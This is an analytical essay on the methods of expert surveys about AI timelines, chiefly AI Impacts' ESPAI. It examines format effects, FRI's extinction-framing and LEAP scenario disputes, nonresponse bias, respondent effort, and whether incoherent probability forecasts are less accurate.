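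**Hints in the probabilities.** The fixed-probabilities form may also influence answers by implying that each probability will be reached. Asking when HLMI becomes 90% likely implies that such a date exists. A doubtful respondent can answer "never", but many people will try to give a year. On the fixed-years form, a row of zeros is an easy and acceptable answer, and the median respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years. This effect would make fixed-probabilities forecasts earlier for every event, which is the pattern in the data. The explanation is a conjecture, since no version of the survey has varied the probabilities on the form.

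A person who names dates for 10% and 90% has produced an 80% interval, which means she thinks the event is 80% likely to fall between those dates. Such intervals are usually too narrow, so the truth falls outside them far more often than it should. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which people either produced an interval for an unknown quantity or judged how likely a ready-made interval was to contain it. Overconfidence was strong when people produced intervals and almost disappeared when they judged them.

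Juslin's group attributes this to how people use memory. When asked about a quantity, people recall a few similar cases. They judge the probability of a given range by the proportion of those cases that fall within it, which is a fair guide to the proportion among all such cases. But when they have to produce a range themselves, they rely on the spread of the recalled cases, which is a poor guide because a small sample tends to miss the extremes.

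The fixed-years format resembles judging, and the fixed-probabilities format resembles producing. Overly narrow intervals should therefore make the fixed-probabilities curve too steep around the right centre. It would be lower than the other curve in early years and higher in late ones. The table above shows it higher at 10, 20 and 40 years. Narrow intervals can account for some of the difference at 40 years, where the forecasts are furthest apart, but they should lower the curve at 10 years, so something else must be shifting the whole curve.

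Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years from now divides the future into four periods: the next decade, the decade after it, the 20 years after that, and everything later. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the options they see. They suggest that people start from the equal split and adjust too little for what they know. The bias appeared across five studies, both with separate events and with ranges of a continuous quantity. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people, showed some.

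With four periods, an equal split would mean 25% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. The median answers for HLMI were 10%, 30% and 50%. If respondents did start from the equal split, it pulled their answers towards earlier dates and narrowed the gap between the two formats, so this bias does not explain the HLMI effect. For the retail salesperson, the bias would work in the other direction, because people who supplied dates put the 50% chance sooner than the 20 years an equal split implies.

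No single explanation accounts for all the results. The hint in the fixed-probabilities form best fits the direction of the shift, but it has the least direct evidence. The other factors probably make the shift larger for some events than for others.

### Which format deserves more trust?

There would be no need to average the two formats if one were clearly more accurate. The closest experimental comparison is *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, by Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues (2008). Participants made a series of comparisons in both methods. One method fixed a probability, shown as a segment of a wheel, and narrowed down the matching value of the quantity, while the other fixed a value and narrowed down its probability.

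Fixing the value gave slightly better results. Participants' answers were more often in a logically possible order and were somewhat more accurate and precise. Participants also finished a little faster, and most preferred the method. Together with the work on intervals, these results modestly favor the fixed-years format, and therefore the later HLMI date it produces.

The advantage is too small to justify dropping the 2040 date in favour of 2057. Participants in the experiment reached each answer through several comparisons, while ESPAI respondents type a number into a box. More importantly, researchers can score such experiments only on quantities whose values they can look up. A method that helps people express what they know about such a quantity may not help when nobody knows much. The HLMI effect also shifts the whole forecast, while these studies mainly concern how well people express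 their uncertainty around a forecast.

The cautious reading is to treat the two dates as limits on what the survey can establish. "Somewhere between 2040 and 2057, depending on how one asks" is a less quotable result than "2047", but it is closer to what the researchers said. It is also still informative, since even the later date rules out the view that AI researchers as a group consider human-level AI a matter for the next century. (FAOL is another matter.)

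### Extinction in percentages and in "1 in X"

Other groups of respondents can be moved much further. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and studies how people forecast, published a striking case in 2023. Its respondents were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers. When they stated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. With a different form, the median was 1 in 15 million. The ratio is

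0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

The second form asked respondents to complete "1 in X" instead of writing a percentage, and it first showed them examples of unlikely events. One example, which Grace describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, was death by lightning, at 1 in 300,000. The "1 in X" scale makes tiny probabilities easy to write. The examples give people a comparison, so anyone who feels that extinction must be less likely than death by lightning will write a number above 300,000. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

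Grace denies that ESPAI's own 5% median for extinction or similarly severe outcomes is an illusion of this kind. A researcher who believed the probability was 0.0001% but thought the answer had to be a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant minuscule probabilities. Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If the percentages were a mistake, one would expect people to lower them after more thought.

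Grace's point about whole numbers is weaker than it seems, because it applies equally well to FRI's respondents, whose median was also 5% in percentages and still fell sharply when the format changed. The comparison with researchers who have thought more about AI is better evidence, although people who worry about AI are also more likely to have spent time thinking about it. Grace is right that a lower answer is not automatically more accurate. If examples of freak accidents make people give smaller numbers, the examples may be causing the error.

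For timelines, the experiment matters mostly for very low probabilities. Somebody who writes 0% for FAOL within ten years might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and the answer doesn't show which. The middle of the HLMI distribution doesn't have this problem, because nobody who means one in a million writes 30% for HLMI within 20 years. The factor of 750,000 is therefore not a reason to discount the HLMI dates, where the measured effect of the format is a factor of two.

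### The three scenarios in LEAP

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys technical and non-technical experts about AI. A question in its first report became the subject of a long argument in November 2025, after a forum user called Yarrow published *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

The question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually say each description best matched what had happened. On average they expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

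Yarrow objected that the "slow progress" scenario was not slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and make a song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major label. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. As later evidence that this minimum was too high, she cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where such robots were not predicted until mid-2032. The question offered no option in which AI barely improved, so it might have led panelists to treat rapid change as normal.

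One of the LEAP report's authors, not speaking officially for FRI, replied that "best match" covers worlds with even less progress than the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions allow very low forecasts. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, that tired respondents also give worse answers, and that some people had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, added that panelists gave the slow scenario only a modest share, suggesting they did not find it an absurdly high minimum.

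Yarrow answered, correctly, that one can't detect a wording effect from a single wording. If most panelists had chosen the slow scenario, one could have argued that they saw through the framing, and since few did, one could argue that the framing didn't trouble them. AI Impacts knows about its format effect only because it gave different forms to random halves of its sample. The scenario question had only one form, so the possible bias from its wording has not been measured.

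However, her proposed remedy would also influence the answers. If people lean towards an equal split, as Fox and Clemen found, a fourth scenario with almost no progress would attract some support merely by being on the list. That might move the result closer to the panelists' real opinions or further from them. No list of scenarios is neutral, so it is sensible to try more than one.

FRI did correct a separate mistake. It had described the 23% as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress, but panelists had predicted the share of votes that scenario would get. The two can differ greatly. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that the moderate scenario will fit best and still expect 23% of colleagues to vote for rapid progress.

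The LEAP author defended the design by arguing that a future vote gives a vague question a definite outcome, so good predictions can be rewarded. But a commenter who had been one of the forecasters admitted that he had misdescribed the question himself. By early December 2025, after a blogger called titotal had pressed the point, FRI had reworded the result as a forecast of what panelists would say, but left the scenarios unchanged. The correction changed what readers could conclude from the numbers. It did not address whether the scenarios had influenced the panel.

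### How unusual are AI researchers?

Effects like these seem to be common whenever people have to turn a vague opinion into a number, and the comparisons do not suggest that AI researchers are unusually easy to sway. College graduates changed their extinction estimates by a far larger factor. Trained decision analysts leaned towards an equal split of the options, although their work should have made them alert to this tendency. In the experiments on intervals, ordinary participants were much more overconfident in one format than in the other.

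This defence is limited, because none of these studies gave AI researchers and another group the same question in the same two formats. The evidence therefore cannot show that researchers are less susceptible than others, or even equally susceptible. Fox and Clemen found a smaller bias among people who knew more about the subject, but a factor of two suggests that AI researchers' knowledge doesn't protect them much, perhaps because knowing how neural networks work doesn't count as knowing when HLMI will arrive.

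A forecast that moves by 17 years with the answer format cannot support a precise date, even if many other people's forecasts would move as much. The comparison with other people matters when a critic shifts weight from the researchers to other forecasters. A format effect is a poor reason to prefer another panel of human forecasters unless that panel has answered in several formats and its forecasts moved less.

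Few panels have published such a test, which makes ESPAI look worse than surveys that use a single wording and have no inconsistency to report. The LEAP author wrote in November 2025 that FRI was testing wording and answer format inside the panel and would publish more about the tests. If LEAP's experts answered the HLMI question in both formats, the ratio between their answers could be compared with the researchers' factor of two. That comparison would not show whether people whose answers change less are also more accurate forecasters, which psychologists have studied directly.

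## Who answers, and how much effort they make

The wording experiments compare random groups of respondents, so they provide no information about the researchers who ignored the invitation, who made up 85% of those AI Impacts reached in 2023. If researchers who expect human-level AI soon are more eager to take part, every version of the question will produce dates that are too early. The answers from those who did respond are also a concern, because most respondents spent a quarter of an hour on a subject that didn't particularly interest them.

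### Response rates since 2016

The share of invited researchers who answer has halved since the first wave. The table adds two surveys of AI researchers by other teams.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
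| ESPAI December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | roughly 100,000 | about 4,250 | 4% |

Both approximate invitation counts are the number of responses divided by the response rate. The 2023 rate excludes 1,607 addresses that AI Impacts found to be dead. If the 2024 count includes dead addresses, and they were as common as in 2023, excluding them gives a 2024 response rate of 11%.

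Portfolio reports that the team excluded almost a quarter of the 2024 responses because they came from people invited by mistake, which left 1,580 of the 2,052. The response rate among researchers who belonged on the list is therefore uncertain. It is still 10% if mistaken invitations were as common among people who didn't respond as among those who did, but 8% if everyone invited by mistake responded.

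In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the 2023 survey's 15% response rate as normal or better. An analysis of 199 online surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as mailing lists grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. The *FAQ* contrasts ESPAI with the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 50% larger than the 2023 wave. Grace writes that O'Donovan and colleagues chose whom to invite by a process that is not transparent, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and do not seem to report any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. This is one survey team's judgment of another, and although it makes ESPAI look careful by the standards of its field, surveys across the field could all have a nonresponse problem.

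### What a low response rate does to an average

A low response rate is not a bias in itself. A random tenth of a school gives a good estimate of the pupils' average height, whereas nine tenths of the school gives a poor one if the missing tenth is the basketball team. The size of the error depends on two things:

bias = ȳ(r) − ȳ = (1 − p) × (ȳ(r) − ȳ(n))

Here p is the response rate, ȳ(r) is the average among respondents, ȳ(n) is the average among non-respondents, and ȳ is the average for everyone. The formula suits ESPAI well because the aggregate forecast for any year is an average of individual probabilities.

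In 2023 the respondents' average chance of HLMI by 2047 was 50%. Suppose the non-respondents' average would have been 40%. With a response rate of 15%, the bias would be 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points, so the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%. At the 2016 response rate of 21% the bias would have been 7.9 points, and at the 2024 rate of 10% it would be 9. Halving the response rate hardly changes the bias if the difference between the two groups stays the same, and if there is no difference, there is no bias whatever the response rate.

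The difference might grow as the response rate falls, because the last people to keep answering could be the enthusiasts. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva examined this in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), a meta-analysis of 59 studies in which researchers had some independent information about the people who didn't respond. They found that the response rate was a poor predictor of bias, and that bias varied a great deal between questions in the same survey. Most of the surveys they covered had much higher response rates than ESPAI, so we can't safely assume that the relation stays weak at 10%. But their result does mean that we can't conclude the answers are skewed just because only 15% of people responded.

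### How far could selection move the dates?

Call researchers "early" if their 50% date for HLMI is at or before the respondents' median, and "late" otherwise. Respondents then split evenly by construction. If early people are k times as likely to answer, their share e of the whole population satisfies

k × e = 1 − e, so e = 1 / (1 + k)

If respondents split evenly, the population is 40% early and 60% late when k = 1.5, and 33% early and 67% late when k = 2.

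These shares can be turned into dates. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median 50% date was 20 years away and the 85th percentile was 50 years away. If answers between these two points follow a lognormal curve, the population's median is as follows.

| How many times as likely early people are to answer | Early share of the population | Median 50% date in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 years away |
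| 1.5 | 40% | 24 years away |
| 2 | 33% | 26 to 27 years away |
| 3 | 25% | 29 years away |

Even a threefold difference in willingness to respond moves the median by less than the 17-year gap between the two answer formats. The shift would be larger if willingness rose steadily as people's predicted dates got earlier, because those with very late dates would then be the most underrepresented.

A commenter on Grace's 2024 post about the survey discussed the same arithmetic for the extinction questions, including how large k could plausibly be. The commenter thought a threefold effect implausible and even a twofold one surprising, because of what statisticians call the piranha problem. If an opinion only loosely related to a survey's stated topic could double the response rate, many other opinions and circumstances should have equally large effects, but they cannot all do so at once.

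This is a fair argument against k = 3, but it is weaker against k = 1.5, because some measured differences in response are already that large. Grace and colleagues found that people who work in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But industry researchers may have obvious reasons for not answering, such as an employer's rules or a lack of time. We can only guess whether opinions about timelines affect response rates as much.

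### What AI Impacts did to limit the bias

The team tried to get responses from people regardless of their opinions. It sent an advance notice, an invitation and at least four reminders. In 2022, 8 to 9% of people responded to the invitation alone, and the reminders roughly doubled that. In 2023, the team first offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

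The invitation was deliberately vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so few people could have decided whether to respond based on the extinction questions. The wording does much less to prevent self-selection on timelines, which anyone would expect in a survey about the future of AI progress. The invitation also linked to earlier waves. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that these links gave no warning of the extinction questions, since the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. But that abstract would also tell a researcher who followed the links that the survey was about timelines.

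Two easy comparisons would test whether interest in the subject affects the dates people give. The first is between people who answered the first email and people who needed four reminders, on the theory that reluctant respondents resemble those who never answered. The second would use people in the 2023 pilot who answered before anyone offered them money. If the unpaid and the reluctant gave similar dates, it would be hard to argue that enthusiasm drives the forecast. Grace suggests a third test, paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how their answers differ.

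### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2023 wave the team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the gap for industry, it found that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted were on average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. (The *FAQ* describes this last group as people who did their undergraduate study in Asia.)

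An imbalance distorts the forecast only if the underrepresented group has different opinions. Women made up about a tenth of those contacted, and they differed mainly in expecting less extreme outcomes, good or bad. The underrepresentation of people with first degrees from Asia matters more, because they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They were 624 of the 1,609 HLMI respondents in the regional comparison, or 39%. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their share of the population is 0.39 / 0.84, or about 46%. Correcting for the missing seven percentage points would make the average date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11, or 0.8 years. This is the largest known imbalance that is tied to timelines.

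Grace and colleagues found no significant relation between the dates respondents predicted for HLMI and either their citations or their years in the field. But those comparisons split respondents into quarters of 36 to 65 people, and with groups that small, a difference of several years could easily go undetected.

The larger limitation is that public records do not contain opinions. Two assistant professors in the same country, with the same number of citations, may disagree completely about when HLMI will arrive. If only the one who expects it early answers, respondents and non-respondents still match on every characteristic the team checked. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they were declining, and twelve out of many thousands did so. Two gave reasons connected with their views. They expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to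 draw attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and they wanted to prevent this.

Grace takes this as a hint that opinion could account for something like 10% of refusals, though she thinks that is too high. Twelve volunteers are too few to establish a percentage, but at 10%, people who refused because of their opinions would make up 8.5% of the population. If they all had late dates and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of the population expecting HLMI within 20 years would fall from half to just under 46%, and the median date would move from 20 years to about 22. Outright refusal on principle is therefore a small problem. A mild, widespread lack of interest among people who think HLMI is far away could distort the results more, and it would go unreported because nobody would click a link to say they weren't interested.

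AI Impacts' best evidence against that possibility is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI will arrive, and only 10.3% said so about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the 7.6% took part only because of their interest, and all of them gave early dates, removing them would again move the median from 20 years to about 22.

For the extinction questions, Grace also looks only at people who had thought about social impacts "a little" or "very little", and their median is still 5%. It remains 5% even if she assumes that everyone who left early or skipped the question was among the least worried. These are strong checks on the extinction answers, but Groves and Peytcheva's result is a reason not to assume that other questions would pass them too. The extinction median is also unusually hard to shift because so many people wrote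 exactly 5%. The HLMI date comes from averaged curves, so it has no similarly common answer to keep it stable. The team has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could repeat the first check on the dates.

### Researchers who were never on the list

Besides people who were invited but didn't respond, the surveys miss those who were never invited because they had not published at the chosen venues. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, were probably underrepresented in 2024 because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

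The absence of researchers at frontier labs probably makes the forecast later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than people at frontier labs about explosive growth from AI that improves itself. The interviewees were not a random sample, and expecting explosive growth is not the same as expecting it soon, but someone who expects AI to speed up AI research has a reason to name an earlier date.

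Finding these people by other means can also bias the sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited them through its own contacts. Palisade concedes that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Writing to every author at six venues is a much more neutral way to recruit.

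*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a bias in the opposite direction, in which surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Part of this selection may happen before anyone is invited, since people who doubt that AI will amount to much seldom make a career of it. Even a 100% response rate would not correct that part. This is not a problem for a reader who wants to know what AI researchers think, but one who wants to know when HLMI will arrive has a reason to suspect that the whole profession's forecasts tend to be too early.

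The known imbalances in who answered shift the HLMI date in different directions, and most of those that can be measured shift it by only a year or two. It would be hard to justify moving the date by a decade because of them. The five-year move from 2047 to 2042 is also hard to attribute entirely to researchers changing their minds, because the response rate fell by a third between those two waves and nobody knows whether the people who dropped out would have given later dates.

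### A quarter of an hour

Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent took 16 minutes on the 2023 survey. Each milestone question, whether about a task, an occupation, HLMI or FAOL, required three numbers. Respondents got an average of 6.5 such questions, with about five in the HLMI group and ten in the FAOL group. If they had spent all 16 minutes on these, they would have had about two and a half minutes for each. But they also had to answer questions about past progress, the consequences of HLMI and extinction, so the HLMI forecast probably took most people a minute or two.

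On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, up from 73% in 2022. Another 492 people, 15% of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything.

Some answers show signs of haste or confusion. Of 17,793 answers to milestone questions, the team discarded 568 because they were incomplete and 555 because the probabilities fell over time. The answers with falling probabilities came from 206 people, or 7.5% of those who answered milestone questions. Other people entered a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and the team could correct those answers.

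Some people seem to have misread the fixed-years format in a way that is harder to catch, treating its three boxes as shares that should add up to 100%. A person who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% in the two decades after that should write 20%, 50% and 100%. If she writes 20%, 30% and 50%, her forecast looks much later than she intended. Because correct answers can also add up to 100%, the team deleted answers with that total only if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Misread answers that rose from box to box therefore stayed in if the person made no other visible mistake. Nobody knows how many there are, but they would widen the gap between the two formats.

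Other oddities are weaker evidence of carelessness. The medians are nearly all round numbers, such as 5, 20 and 50 years, but someone whose uncertainty spans decades has no reason to be more precise. Most of the enormous values in the data are the team's code for "never", a legitimate answer. A better example is a question about how much past AI progress would have been lost if inputs such as funding had been half as large. So many respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect a misunderstanding.

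Survey researchers call settling for a good-enough answer "satisficing". The psychologist Jon Krosnick took the word from the economist Herbert Simon in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). Answering a question well takes four steps: working out what it means, searching one's memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and fitting the judgment to the answer format. People who satisfice do some of these steps half-heartedly, or skip the searching and judging and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that people satisfice more when the question is hard, when they have little ability to answer it, and when they have little motivation.

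AI researchers are able to think through the question, at least its technical side. But a date for HLMI is among the hardest things a survey can ask for, and respondents aren't rewarded for care, since the survey pays the same $50 for a careful forecast as for a careless one. The payment may also attract people who want to finish quickly, so although it reduces nonresponse bias, it could increase satisficing.

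The answers are still too orderly for pure guesswork. If respondents had picked plausible numbers at random, every task would have received about the same date, but in 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. New samples also gave similar dates. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier by one year on average, with a standard deviation of two years. People who published only at the newly added venues gave an HLMI date within about three months of the one NeurIPS and ICML authors gave, though the two groups differed by six years on FAOL. These patterns show that the averages contain information about what people were asked, but not that the typical respondent thought hard, since a careful minority could produce them while everyone else added noise.

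AI Impacts' think-aloud pretests are a good way to find confusing wording, which is a problem at Krosnick's first step. But they provide little evidence of how much effort respondents make in the actual survey, because someone who has to explain her reasoning to an interviewer will try harder than someone filling in a web form alone.

AI Impacts cites the 7.6% figure to show that its respondents are not a self-selected group of AI forecasters, and it is good evidence for that. But it also means that more than nine in ten had never taken a particular interest in the question they were answering. Many may have had little idea even of their colleagues' opinions. When the team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much", yet the dates by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving were often decades apart.

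### Would more thought change the dates?

If 15 minutes is too short, people who think for longer should give different and preferably better answers. The most ambitious attempt to get forecasters to think for longer is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran over several months in 2022. Participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. They forecast alone, then worked in teams, and had incentives to persuade one another with written arguments.

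Karger and colleagues, who reported on the tournament, found very little convergence. According to Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' median was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. After months of argument, the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' figure is compatible with the 5% that ESPAI respondents gave in a few minutes, although ESPAI's question includes outcomes short of extinction and most versions of it set no deadline. So lack of time does not explain most of the disagreement about AI, and there is no sign that deliberation would have moved the researchers to a very different number.

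But the tournament is poor evidence about timelines, since extinction depends on much besides when HLMI arrives. Its participants had also agreed to months of work, which makes them a far more selected group than people who take a 16-minute survey for $50. Asking for more effort attracts fewer and more unusual people. A survey team could avoid this by first signing people up for the short version, then paying a random few hundred of them to spend an afternoon on the HLMI question and read arguments on both sides. Any difference between their answers and the rest of the group's would then come from the extra thought and reading.

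ESPAI answers have already been compared by how much prior thought respondents had given the subject, but only for questions about outcomes. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worry may have led respondents to think more. Two of their figures on extremely bad outcomes from HLMI also cannot both be true of the same group. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more put the chance above 10%, but in another, the median for people who had "thought more" is 5%.

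For dates, the nearest substitute is a comparison with people who have worked on the question for much longer than 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues list several forecasts for human-level or transformative AI. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a median of 2043. Ajeya Cotra, who built one of the best-known timeline models, gave 2040 in 2022, and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky gave 2060 in 2021. The Metaculus forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025. The researchers' HLMI date was 2060 in 2022, at the late end of this range, and 2047 in 2023, inside it. Their FAOL dates are far outside it. The definitions differ, and many of these forecasters read one another's work, so their forecasts are not independent. Still, people who thought about the subject for months or years gave dates not far from the researchers' quick answers about HLMI.

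## Whether inconsistent forecasters are inaccurate forecasters

The critics' argument relies on inferring error from inconsistency. That inference can fail, because a person can contradict herself and still be roughly right, or be perfectly consistent and wrong. Most of the relevant research is about incoherence within one person's probabilities.

### The guaranteed cost of incoherence

The usual way to score probabilities is squared error, also called the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Scores are added across events, and lower totals are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25 per event.

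Squaring the error rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%. If the penalty were the unsquared error, she would expect 0.48 for the honest answer and 0.47 for the exaggerated one, so she would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

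The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to all proper scoring rules. By contrast, any alternative to a coherent forecast scores worse than it in at least one outcome.

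De Finetti also had a betting version, which *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) compares with the scoring version. Suppose someone thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI exists in 20 years, and 2 cents is a fair price for the same ticket on FAOL. She will buy the HLMI ticket from you and sell you the FAOL ticket, which leaves her 28 cents down. HLMI implies FAOL, so if the HLMI ticket pays her $1, she also owes you $1 on the FAOL ticket. She loses at least 28 cents in every outcome.

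Those prices are the median answers for 20 years ahead in the 2023 survey, treated as if they came from one forecaster. To find the nearest coherent pair, choose h for HLMI and f for FAOL so as to minimise

(h − 0.30)² + (f − 0.02)², with h ≤ f

The solution is the midpoint, 16% for each. HLMI without FAOL is impossible, which leaves three outcomes.

| After 20 years | Penalty for 30% and 2% | Penalty for 16% and 16% | Gain |
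|---|---|---|---|
| Both exist | 0.70² + 0.98² = 1.450 | 0.84² + 0.84² = 1.411 | 0.039 |
| Only FAOL exists | 0.30² + 0.98² = 1.050 | 0.16² + 0.84² = 0.731 | 0.319 |
| Neither exists | 0.30² + 0.02² = 0.090 | 0.16² + 0.16² = 0.051 | 0.039 |

The coherent pair scores better whatever happens, but the guaranteed part of the gain is small. It equals half the square of the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.28² / 2 = 0.039. Because the gap is squared, the guaranteed gain from correcting a minor inconsistency is tiny, only 0.005 for a gap of ten percentage points. With the survey's mean answers (34.7% and 12.3%) instead of the medians, it is 0.025. If neither event happens, 0.039 is a large share of the forecaster's penalty, but only because that penalty is small. If both happen, it is less than 3% of the penalty.

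Being wrong about the level can add much more to a forecaster's penalty than incoherence does. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL will arrive together or not at all within the 20 years, and that the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 16% for both has an expected penalty 2 × (0.60 − 0.16)² = 0.387 higher than one who says 60% for both. That is ten times the guaranteed penalty from the original incoherence, even though this forecaster is coherent. Someone who answered 2% to both questions would also be coherent, but if both events happened, her penalty would be 1.92, compared with 1.45 for the incoherent forecaster.

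The theorem also doesn't single out 16%. Any shared figure from 15% to 21% beats the original pair in every outcome, and nothing in the mathematics makes it likely that the truth lies in that range. The theorem does give readers a reason not to accept both the HLMI and FAOL forecasts as correct. Unless the two questions meant different things to respondents, readers should reconcile the forecasts somehow, which is different from trusting both of them less.

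### How much correction helps real forecasters

De Finetti's result guarantees an improvement but doesn't establish how large it will be with real people, whose contradictions may be minor or serious. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues measured the improvement in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, using five sets of forecasts about stocks, the economy, basketball and housing. Each forecaster had judged 10 simple events and 24 compound ones, such as "this share outperforms the index *and* GDP rises", which gave them many opportunities to contradict themselves.

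The researchers moved each forecaster's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, as in the example above. Separately, they pooled everyone's forecasts and corrected the pool. The table gives the average penalty per event.

| Forecasters | Original answers | Each person corrected | Plain average | Pooled and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 MBA students on stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
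| 31 students on the economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| 29 basketball fans on one game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 36 basketball fans on another game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| 17 Houston homeowners on housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person's contradictions cut the penalty by between 9% and 19%, a respectable gain for a procedure that uses no information about the world. It also widened the gap between the average probability people gave to events that happened and the average they gave to events that didn't, an improvement the theorem doesn't guarantee. For the stock forecasts this gap rose from 0.064 to 0.109, and it rose in the other four sets too.

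But both before and after the correction, the MBA students and the homeowners scored worse than 0.25, which is what they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Removing their contradictions did not give them the knowledge they lacked about the stock market or house prices.

Plain averaging, which ignores coherence, beat individual correction in four of the five sets. Pooling and correcting together reduced the penalty by 3% to 14% compared with the plain average. ESPAI already averages its respondents, so these figures suggest it has most of the available benefit. However, averages of a few dozen people on short-range questions are only a rough guide to a survey of thousands.

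Two later studies extended the method. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) adapted it for experts who decline some of the questions, and reported gains competitive with those of rival methods. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) applied it to a probability task given to intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses. Making the analysts' probabilities coherent improved their accuracy, so the benefit isn't limited to students and sports fans. As in the earlier studies, the gain came from correcting people's answers, which leaves open whether the less coherent analysts knew less.

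### Giving consistent people more weight

To find out whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, we have to compare forecasters with each other. If the inconsistent ones are less accurate, an average that gives them less weight should be more accurate than one that weights everyone equally.

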